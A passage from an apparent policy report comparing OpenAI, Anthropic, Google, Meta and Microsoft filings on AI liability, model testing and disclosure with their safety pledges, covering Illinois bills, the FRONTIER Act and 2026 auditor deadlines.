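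Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. In the nerve agent example, the families would have had to show that the developer knew it was taking such a risk, and a skipped test alone might not prove that. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that this standard is unusual for highly dangerous activities, where a defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". Weil is not neutral, since he has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, but this bill's text supports his complaint that developers would have got a lot of protection for little effort.

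The threshold also had the odd effect of making it harder to hold a developer liable for a larger disaster. If the nerve agent had killed 60 people and injured nobody else, ordinary negligence law would have applied, but if it had killed 150, the families would have had to prove recklessness. The largest disasters may warrant different rules, since one of them could bankrupt a developer, but the nuclear industry's rules provide money for victims, while SB 3444 set up no fund. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear companies fund insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to PPC Land.

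Some developers could have qualified without meeting the main conditions. A company would not have needed a new protocol or report for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A company with a suitable protocol would also have been "deemed" compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI or made an agreement letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

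### OpenAI's support, and what it later disowned

Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's global affairs team, testified for SB 3444. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that she criticised a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. The parts of her testimony that reporters quoted do not defend the bill's liability shield. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice told Wired that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

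In May, Niedermeyer rejected the central part of the bill in written testimony to the Illinois Senate. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," she wrote (quoted in Transformer and reprinted in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards common national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbour for approval.

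An earlier filing partly supports this account. In August 2025 Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California's governor on OpenAI's behalf to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it signed a framework such as the EU code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 3444 offered much the same two routes, so OpenAI had a reason to like the bill apart from its liability shield. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by nomadsvagabonds, attacked the 2025 proposal as a safe harbour too, but that proposal offered protection from state regulation and did not ask California to stop victims from suing large developers. Lehane mentioned liability only to warn that a liability regime could drive smaller companies out of the state.

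The structure of SB 3444 makes the explanation harder to accept. The bill made publishing a condition of the liability shield, not a separate duty, so a version without the shield would have required almost nothing of developers. A company could prefer the bill's other features, but OpenAI testified for the whole bill without objecting to the shield, and so was asking legislators to pass the shield too. A coder should record support for the shield in the first testimony and opposition in the second, regardless of why OpenAI changed its position.

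OpenAI gave up little by disavowing the liability shield, because the shield was already unlikely to pass. PPC Land reports that Cunningham had told Politico in mid-April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Senate never voted on SB 3444. It sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's status page for *SB3444* (2026).

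### What Anthropic supported instead

Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told Fortune that SB 3444 would give companies "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the bill's protection, which covered only critical harms and left intentional or reckless developers exposed to liability. Fernandez made the comment to the press rather than in a filing, but Anthropic clearly opposed the bill and preferred SB 3261.

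Illinois's SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report serious incidents and hire outside auditors. Large chatbot providers would also have had to plan for harm to children and report deaths and injuries. The state's attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $50,000 per violation from these providers and up to $1 million from large frontier developers. Munis writes that developers "would be held liable" under the bill if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe distress, but the bill contained no such rule and no mention of injured families being able to claim anything.

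Illinois legislators were therefore choosing between SB 3444, which would have taken away claims that victims could otherwise bring, and SB 3261, which would have left those claims roughly as they were. SB 3261 might still have helped victims indirectly, because it would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and Illinois courts can treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence.

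SB 3261 was still in committee in mid-May, with no recorded votes, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026). By then legislators had moved its main ideas on catastrophic risk into SB 315, a 2025 bill that they rewrote with floor amendments. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, although NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes fierce opposition from the rest of the technology lobby. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

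SB 315 has two clauses on liability. The first rules out a private right of action, so private parties cannot sue a developer simply for breaking the Act. Legislators added it by amendment, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The second preserves every right and remedy that people have under existing law. A bereaved family can therefore still sue a developer for negligence, and SB 315 gives the developer no protection against that claim.

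The text passed by the Illinois Senate also lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that violates its own safety framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties may matter to a company's reputation, but $3 million is 0.3 percent of a billion-dollar loss. After a catastrophe, most of the money at stake would still depend on ordinary injury law.

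In April, an OpenAI spokesperson had already told Politico that the company would work with states on a framework with penalties similar to those in California and New York, PPC Land reports. A company can consistently accept a limited fine and still want protection from victims' claims, which could be far larger. OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315 shows that it would accept a law without a liability shield, but not that it wants developers to face more liability than they do now.

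### The 2024 letters on SB 1047

Two years earlier, both companies had written to California officials about SB 1047, the vetoed frontier safety bill. Liability was central to Anthropic's letters, while OpenAI did not mention it.

In a letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee dated 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made a long list of changes. It objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which practices worked, so officials might well enforce the wrong ones.

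It wanted the law to require every company with a very expensive model to publish a safety plan, but to let the company decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act against a company that failed to publish or carry out a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its plan. If a defect in the plan had materially contributed to the catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if a terrorist had also caused it.

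Anthropic compared a model with a laptop to explain why a developer should answer for someone else's crime. A laptop maker can't realistically stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack. Anthropic argued that a developer, by contrast, can train a model to refuse and therefore has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it. This duty would have helped the families in the nerve agent example with their hardest problem, the terrorist's part in the deaths.

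In the same letter, Anthropic noted that 16 companies had committed at Seoul to publish frameworks similar to these plans, and it described the plans as records of what a company believes reasonable care to be. Under its proposal, a weak framework published to satisfy the Seoul pledge could have been used in court against the company that published it.

Anthropic had its own interests here too. Its changes would have eliminated the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and let companies write their own plans. Liability after harm occurs deters a company less when the damage could exceed everything it owns, because the company can't lose more than that. A regulator that can act early doesn't have this problem, although it may act on bad rules, as Anthropic feared.

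Legislators accepted many of the changes. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It listed the clearer standard of care among the main benefits. Anthropic did not endorse the bill, but it supported making developers more clearly liable, which none of its pledges had required.

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. The company argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the dangers concerned national security, and that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The bill included liability provisions, but OpenAI did not cite them among its reasons or address who should pay for harm, so the letter should be coded "silent" on liability.

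The letter cites OpenAI's voluntary commitments of July 2023 as evidence that federal efforts were already under way, and uses them to argue against binding state requirements. At one point it mistakenly describes the commitments as part of President Biden's executive order, which came three months later. Wiener replied that SB 1047 asked laboratories to formalise safety evaluations they had already publicly committed to perform, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki.

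### The White House request and Europe

The 2025 responses to the White House add little on liability, since officials had not asked about it. Google argued most directly that a developer often can't see or control how others use its model, and so should not be responsible for their misuse. This conflicts with Anthropic's laptop argument more than with any pledge. Google is right that a developer can't watch everything customers do with its model, especially if they run it on their own computers. But the developer does control how it trains and tests the model before release, and Anthropic's proposal concerned failures at that stage.

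OpenAI requested relief from state rules, which is not the same as requesting immunity. That relief could include or exclude state liability laws, depending on how Congress wrote it.

In Europe, the main consultation on liability for AI closed in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The filings therefore contain little about frontier models, and they predate the pledges. Google, for example, told the European Commission in 2020 that existing liability law largely worked and cautioned against extending strict liability to AI. A coder can't fairly compare that position with a promise Google made in 2023.

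The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, if the product is put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A company that campaigned against the AI Liability Directive may therefore still face strict liability in Europe.

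### Should following a published plan protect a company?

The case for a safe harbour starts from legal uncertainty. A developer must take reasonable care, but courts have hardly begun to decide what that means for a frontier model, so a company can't know in advance what a jury will expect. A safe harbour lists specific procedures and gives companies that follow them some protection from liability. It may also lead to more complete records. If every worrying test result could become evidence in a lawsuit, a company's lawyers might prefer fewer tests, or fewer notes about them.

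Anthropic started from the same uncertainty but reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that if experts don't yet know which procedures prevent catastrophes, following a procedure is poor evidence of care, and the law should give companies a reason to find out what works. In its August 2024 letter, it warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval.

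This objection applies strongly to SB 3444. The developer would have written its own protocol, and the bill set no minimum standard for the tests in it. The developer could publish a "high-level summary" of each part and redact trade secrets and proprietary information. Nobody outside the company had to check whether the summaries were true. A plaintiff could have challenged the company's claim to the shield, but only after the disaster. SB 3261 also allowed redactions, but it required companies to justify them and keep the unredacted text for five years.

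American courts have long been reluctant to let an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. The court ruled that a whole industry could fall short of reasonable prudence. Under SB 3444, a developer whose published protocol fell short in the same way would have kept its liability protection unless someone proved recklessness.

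A stricter safe harbour could answer much of this criticism. Ohio's requires companies to follow cybersecurity standards that they did not write. An AI version could require an outside standard and an outside check, and give the company a presumption of care that victims could rebut with evidence. But outside bodies would need to know which tests should qualify a company for protection, and Anthropic's doubts about early rules apply to those bodies too.

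Another possibility is to require AI companies to carry insurance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico that this would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks realistically, PPC Land reports. Weil was wary of copying the nuclear arrangement in full, because scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents and there is no similar consensus for AI. He argued that if a government covered the largest AI losses without strong safety rules, it would be giving up on reducing those risks.

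### Does asking for a shield contradict a safety pledge?

A company can pledge to take responsibility for safety and still ask for protection from liability without contradicting itself, because being responsible for preventing an accident is different from having to pay for one. Similarly, a driver can promise to drive carefully and still prefer a no-fault system, in which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries. But no-fault insurance still pays the injured person, whereas SB 3444 would have left many victims with nothing from the developer.

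The wording of the pledges does not settle whether the filings match them. The clearest claim of responsibility is in the White House pact of September 2026, but OpenAI had disowned the liability shield four months earlier, so it would be unfair to judge its original testimony by the pact. When OpenAI backed SB 3444, the relevant promises were those of 2023 and the Seoul commitments.

SB 3444's main route to liability protection supported the Seoul promise to set risk thresholds and not deploy a model that exceeds them. A developer that broke its own protocol before release would have lost the protection, so the bill offered companies a reward for keeping their pledge.

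The "deemed compliant" routes weakened that link. They required a developer to have produced a protocol but did not explicitly require it to have followed the protocol. Read literally, they would have let a developer that had accepted the EU requirements release a model in breach of its own protocol and keep the liability shield unless victims proved recklessness. OpenAI may have been close to qualifying, since Lehane announced in the 2025 letter that the company intended to sign the EU code and had committed to work with the federal testing centre. A court might have read the clause more strictly, and a federal agreement or the EU code would have imposed its own duties.

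The literal reading would have removed one of the few consequences for OpenAI of breaking its Seoul promise, though the promise would still have applied. Anthropic's 2024 proposal, by contrast, would have made a company more likely to pay if its poor safety plan led to deaths.

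## Do companies' filings on evaluations match their pledges?

In 2023 the large AI developers promised to test their new models and let outsiders attack them to find weaknesses. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the law to require much of that testing, and Google wanted an industry-funded regulator to oversee developers. These proposals fit the pledges fairly well. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal fit them less well, because it called for a voluntary arrangement with the government instead of the licences the company had supported two years earlier.

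The companies disagree most about what should happen after a bad evaluation result. Anthropic has proposed to lawmakers several ways to block a dangerous model, OpenAI would let the developer decide whether to release it, and Meta rejects government review before release. All three positions are consistent with the companies' pledges, none of which gave an outsider the power to stop a release.

### Four questions about any testing rule

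Suppose a company's staff discover, shortly before release, that a new model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The case raises the questions of whether the law required the company to test for this, whether anyone outside the company would have run the same test, who learns the result, and whether the company is still allowed to release the model.

The 2023 and Seoul pledges leave it to companies to run the tests, pick the outside testers, write the public reports and judge whether a model is too risky to release. A company can want a strict rule on one of these points and no rule on another, so lawmakers learn little from its support for "mandatory testing" until they know its position on all four.

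### What the companies asked for in 2023

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, requested comments on how audits and assessments could make AI trustworthy. It received more than 1,400. The deadline was 12 June, more than five weeks before the White House announced the companies' first joint pledge, so the letters can't contradict that pledge, but they do show what companies wanted before making it.

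OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. It suggested that licence holders could be required to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Officials can refuse a licence, so OpenAI was accepting that a government might stop a model.

Anthropic asked for a requirement that outsiders red-team advanced models before release, either through a central body or through researchers with access to the model. It asked for this, and for public money for better tests, although it admitted that nobody yet had a robust and comprehensive way to evaluate such systems.

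Google argued against a new AI department, preferring that existing regulators oversee AI in their own sectors with technical advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That arrangement works better for loan-approval software than for general-purpose models, which no sector's regulator oversees.

In a policy paper published that May, Microsoft proposed a new regulator that would license both powerful models and the data centres used to train them, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026).

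The NTIA recommended in March 2024 that the government require independent evaluations of high-risk AI, but it had no power to impose them.

### The March 2025 letters

When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, Anthropic again called for mandatory testing, this time for national security risks. OpenAI instead proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, IBM preferred voluntary assessments to mandatory third-party audits, and Microsoft favoured voluntary standards.

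Future of Life Institute recorded that Google wanted federal leadership on development standards and warned that state rules could hinder innovation. Federal standards can be voluntary or binding, so this request doesn't show whether Google wanted mandatory testing. Meta's position drew less attention because, unlike its rivals, it had not publicised its letter by the time Fortune (2025) compared the submissions, two days after the deadline. Meta's letter stressed speed and open models.

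OpenAI moved furthest from its 2023 position, and its letter is difficult to code. OpenAI did not ask officials to rule out compulsory tests, so "silent" is the cautious choice. But it paired the voluntary federal scheme with relief from state rules. If the government had accepted both, a developer could have declined every outside test without breaking an American law on frontier models, and OpenAI alone would have decided whether to keep its promise to have its models red-teamed.

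The change of administration explains some of this, because officials asked in 2023 how to hold AI companies accountable and in 2025 how to keep America dominant in AI. But Anthropic received the same question as everyone else in 2025 and still asked for a duty.

### New proposals in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the government had begun to hold up releases without a specific law to guide it. In June the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. That month Trump also signed an order asking companies for early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final version cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30.

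This gave developers a practical reason to want a statute, since one can limit how long officials may delay a model. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, complained about "an undefined federal process" as well as the familiar patchwork of state laws.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published detailed proposals in June. The proposals differ a good deal on each of the four questions, although by mid-July Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as converging on "remarkably similar prescriptions". The three leaders had converged on the need for regulation.

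These documents are policy papers that no agency requested. The companies addressed them to lawmakers, so they are useful evidence of what each company wants, but the companies also wrote them for customers, employees and the press. A company commits itself less in such a paper than in a letter about specific clauses of a bill.

The table's rows for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google draw on the companies' own papers. The rows for Meta and Microsoft rely on Pielemeier and colleagues, who compared five companies in November 2026. Their source for Meta is Mark Zuckerberg's essay *The Future Is for Everyone*. For Microsoft they used the 2023 paper, which is more than three years old and shouldn't be taken as the company's current view.

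| Company and source | Should the law require tests? | Who would test or check? | Who would see the results? | Could a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), 2 June | Yes, for severe risks | The developer, a federal centre, certified assessors and an annual auditor | The public would get the federal findings; assessors would report to the federal centre | No, the developer would decide |
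| Anthropic: Anthropic (2026), June | Yes, for four kinds of catastrophic risk | The developer and an independent evaluator | The public, through the developer's summaries and the evaluator's review | Yes, under some of the options it offers |
| Google: Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), June | Developers would follow their own frameworks until common standards exist | The developer, with an audit firm checking procedures | The new regulator, in confidence | Unclear |
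| Meta: Zuckerberg's essay, in Pielemeier and colleagues, November 2026 | Unclear | The government, using partly trained models | No public reporting mentioned | No, it rejects review before release |
| Microsoft: 2023 paper, in Pielemeier and colleagues, November 2026 | Yes, as part of licensing | Outside testers, under the licensing scheme | The public, through annual transparency reports | Yes, through the licence |

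### Who would run the tests?

OpenAI would give the main role in evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. Outside organisations certified by CAISI would also assess developers periodically, looking especially at progress towards AI that improves itself and at powerful models used only inside a company. A separate auditor would check each year whether a large developer was following its own safety framework.

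CAISI would have to finish each evaluation by a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline because it was short of people or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". This would stop a slow agency from holding up a model indefinitely. But the evaluation requirement would also lapse whenever Congress underfunded CAISI, and developers would have less reason to lobby for its budget.

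The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions OpenAI's plan to build a market of private assessors from scratch. It suggests that a government team might be quicker and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs to examine.

Anthropic's proposal relies more on private evaluators, at least at first. Developers would run their own tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage an evaluator with no financial stake in the company. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators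 and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

Google's proposal involves much less contact with the models. Google wants a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), funded by industry and supervised by a federal agency. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board. Established audit firms would carry out annual "procedural" audits of whether a developer had followed its own framework. The auditors would read a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, and the developer could address their findings before they finalised the report.

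An auditor could complete a review of documents without ever using the model, so it differs from the external red-teaming Google promised in 2023. Google's paper does raise the possibility of compulsory "substantive" audits, but only after the FARO has adopted technical standards.

Google's paper is also unclear about whether the early audits would be compulsory. It says laboratories "could" hire auditors, but a later passage refers to audit requirements. Google's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "independent, voluntary". A coder should follow this summary and record that Google does not request a legal duty at this stage.

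Meta proposes that companies give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. Officials would see models earlier than under the other plans. But developers add many of a model's skills and safeguards late in training, so officials couldn't tell from an early version how safe the released one will be. Pielemeier and colleagues found no reference to external audits in Zuckerberg's essay.

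### Who could stop a release?

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Pielemeier and colleagues report that OpenAI didn't address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, but they don't list the blueprint among their sources for the company.

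OpenAI's position may have changed since then. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called on governments to set shared safety bars for when AI development should slow or stop, but he didn't say who would enforce them against an unwilling company. He also repeated that OpenAI would hold back systems it could not make safe, as its Preparedness Framework requires, which again leaves OpenAI to judge whether a system is safe.

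Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for officials to have the power to "block or deter" releases that could well lead to catastrophe. That phrase covers a wide range of laws, since a fine can deter a release without blocking it. Anthropic's June framework therefore gives lawmakers several options. An agency could step in if a developer skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant catastrophic risk. It could fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

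Several of the optional safeguards would weaken this power considerably. One would make the agency go to court for every remedy. Another would forbid it to act on its own view of the risk, so even if government scientists thought a model was dangerous, the agency could not act as long as the company and a qualified evaluator had properly concluded that it was safe.

Anthropic has changed its position since its 2024 letters on SB 1047, in which it opposed most enforcement before harm had occurred. In 2026 it proposed an agency that could act before anyone was hurt. The proposal still limits the agency's use of its own judgment about risk, which reflects Anthropic's earlier worry that officials would enforce the wrong practices.

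Under Google's plan, before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied suitable testing standards. Google doesn't explain what the FARO could do if it doubted the attestation. The bodies it offers as precedents have very different powers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can expel a brokerage firm, subject to review by the SEC, but the American Medical Association can't take away a doctor's licence, because state boards issue those.

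Zuckerberg objects to review before release on the grounds that a delay "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead. That is a real concern if competitors are close behind, but the objection is weaker against reviews that fit within the time a company already spends on its own final tests.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a detailed version of these ideas in the House of Representatives. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a system in which a developer's duties grow with its size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

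| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus a licensed verifier that judges whether the framework is good enough |

Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The verifier would report at least every six months and would examine models the company used only internally. Both kinds of report would become public in redacted form.

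A company with a weak safety framework could pass the audit every year by following it faithfully, but a verifier could still find the framework inadequate. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares verification to a crash test of the product. Its author works for Fathom, which helped to develop the verifier model. The comparison is a little generous to the bill, because verifiers would assess a company's policies, monitoring and safeguards, and the bill leaves them to propose how much hands-on testing that involves.

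Developers would not need a verifier's approval to release a model. But a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

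On 15 September, Lehane told a roundtable of lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for such a federal mandate. OpenAI's June blueprint had already asked for compulsory annual audits, but now the company was supporting a mandate in an actual bill. The emergency orders fit poorly with the same blueprint, which left deployment decisions to developers. Because a company that supports "parts" of a bill remains free to oppose the rest, coders should record only the parts it names.

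The bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

OpenAI has also supported audits in state law. In July, Lehane listed them among three core elements that every state should adopt, along with published safety frameworks and incident reports. He warned states against conducting "highly technical reviews" that federal experts could do better. By September, OpenAI was endorsing two California bills that would expand the industry of outside assessors. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules for AI auditors. Lehane still preferred federal assessments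 but wanted California to act while Congress had not.

Both bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's endorsement could still influence the governor but not the bills' text. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some bills after a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also listed SB 53 among the state laws that OpenAI "has supported". That overstates OpenAI's support in 2025, when he asked California's governor to let developers comply through federal or European arrangements instead.

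### Would an early law lock in bad tests?

The main principled argument against mandatory testing is that the tests are not ready. Evaluators are still learning which results predict harm outside the laboratory. If Congress wrote today's tests into law, they could remain in force long after researchers had found better ones. Developers would have a reason to train models to pass the required tests, and a pass might reassure the public without making anyone safer. A poor test could also hold back a harmless model.

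Google relies on this argument when it asks for procedural audits until technical standards exist. Anthropic made a similar point in 2025, when it wanted federal transparency rules that would not lock in particular technical approaches.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that a law can require testing without naming the tests. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases argued that verifiers make the framework "adaptive in a way static rules never could". Under the bill, an organisation applying for a verifier's licence would propose its own methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete.

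Waiting also does little to create better evaluators, because few organisations will train staff for work that no one has to buy. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no mature field of independent evaluators, but it would still require companies to engage an evaluator within six months. OpenAI would wait until CAISI was ready before making federal evaluations compulsory, which is safer only if someone makes sure that CAISI becomes ready.

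The reply is a good answer to the claim that any testing law would freeze the science, but it is weaker when a test result can block a model, because a flexible evaluator with poor methods will still make poor decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can calculate either with much confidence. The Act also makes licensed verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so fear of losing their licence would have to keep them careful.

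Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If the department took all 180 days, the deadline would fall about a year and a half after enactment at the earliest.

Immature tests are therefore a good reason to be careful about automatic bans, but not to keep outsiders away from the models, since evaluators improve their methods by testing models. Google makes a separate argument for keeping audit reports confidential, which is that this protects security findings and intellectual property.

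### Each company against its own promise

The fairest standard for judging these positions is the 2023 commitment to internal and external red-teaming. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all signed it, and it was still in force in 2026. It covered societal risks such as bias as well as national security.

In their filings, OpenAI and Anthropic both support requirements narrower than their pledges. Each would require companies to test their own models and let outsiders test them too, but only for severe or catastrophic risks. In every round of filings since 2023, Anthropic has asked for some mandatory testing. OpenAI's position has changed, so one year's filings don't represent it. It supported licences in 2023, a voluntary partnership in 2025, and compulsory federal evaluations without a veto in 2026.

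Google supports a duty to follow a published framework, which would include the company's own risk assessments. It says the least about outside testing. It would give the government early access to some advanced models under Trump's voluntary June order, and it treats compulsory audits of the models themselves as a possibility for later.

Meta opposes government review before release, but this doesn't conflict with its 2023 promise, which let it choose its own testers. Zuckerberg's silence on audits shouldn't count as opposition to them. Microsoft asked for more in its 2023 paper than it promised two months later, and for less in its 2025 letter.

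A company's stance on the law is also a poor guide to how much it tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a broader set of evaluations and used a varied group of outside testers. Anthropic, which favors giving the government more power, led five of the other domains.

Supporting an audit law may also require little of these companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the state laws that have passed are modest and mirror what industry already does, while stronger versions failed. The clauses on blocking a release are therefore a better test of how much outside control a company will accept.

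### The December deadlines

The White House pact of September 2026 added a promise to hire outside auditors but set no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six signatories. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as SpaceX (now the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the pact, which a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls a "nonbinding accord".

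By 31 December 2026, each company must set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for minimum control standards and board reviews follow in January. The standards are due by 31 January. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

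On this schedule, the companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired in December could start by checking a company against its own safety framework, much as Google proposed in June. The contract each company writes will determine whether its auditor also gets to test the models.

The new promise goes further than Zuckerberg's essay, which doesn't mention audits, and further than an audit that Google could have declined. But it falls short of what OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress to require. OpenAI wanted audits to be legally required, and Anthropic wanted an evaluator who could use the models and publish a review. Both companies could give their auditors that access and let them publish without a new law.

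## Do companies' filings on disclosure match their pledges?

In their filings on disclosure, AI companies mostly dispute how often they should report, to which government, and how confidential the reports should be. When the US Commerce Department proposed mandatory safety reports in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for changes to the details but did not object to mandatory reporting itself. That fits their 2023 promise to share information about risks with governments.

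Companies' filings match their pledges less closely on public disclosure. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept other arrangements in place of the state's own rules. Those arrangements would have let a developer comply without publishing much of what OpenAI had promised to publish. A year later, OpenAI publicly asked California to expand the law it had tried to soften.

### Who gets to see the information

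Suppose testers discover a prompt that makes a model give working instructions for a nerve agent. Publishing the prompt would help anyone who wants the instructions. Reporting it confidentially would let officials check whether other companies' models have the same flaw. A public report could still disclose that the flaw existed, how serious it was and whether the developer fixed it.

Unlike release reports, incident reports follow unexpected events and need to be published quickly. A company can publish excellent reports at every release and still wait weeks to disclose that one of its models broke into someone else's computers.

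In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised both to publish reports on new models and to share information with governments. They set no timetable for sharing information and said almost nothing about incidents. A company can oppose a duty to publish without opposing a duty to tell an agency, so a coder should record the two separately.

### The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

The Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024 is the closest the United States has come to a binding federal rule on frontier AI through notice and comment. Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), companies would have had to report training runs of more than 10^26 computing operations. They would also have had to report acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast links between its machines. At that peak, a cluster would need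 about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice.

Each quarter, a company would have emailed the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of such activities, including any it planned for the six months after the list was due. The bureau would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to supply anything missing from its answers, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

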